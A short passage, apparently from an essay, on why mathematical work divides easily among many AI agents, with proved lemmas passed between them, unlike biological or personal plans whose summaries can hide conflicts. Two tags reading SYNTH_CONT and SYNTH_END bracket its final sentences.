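Mathematics is also easier to divide than most work. An agent can hand over a proved lemma, a smaller result used in a larger proof, and the next agent can rely on it without knowing how the first one found it. The biologist's plans for the laboratory and for the parent's care can't be checked the way a proof can, and a summary of either plan could leave out the one date on which they clash.

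The agents would also have less to search for if the developer gave them a promising method. Most of the 880,000 agent-hours might then go into working out the method's details, which is easier to divide among many agents than the search for a method.
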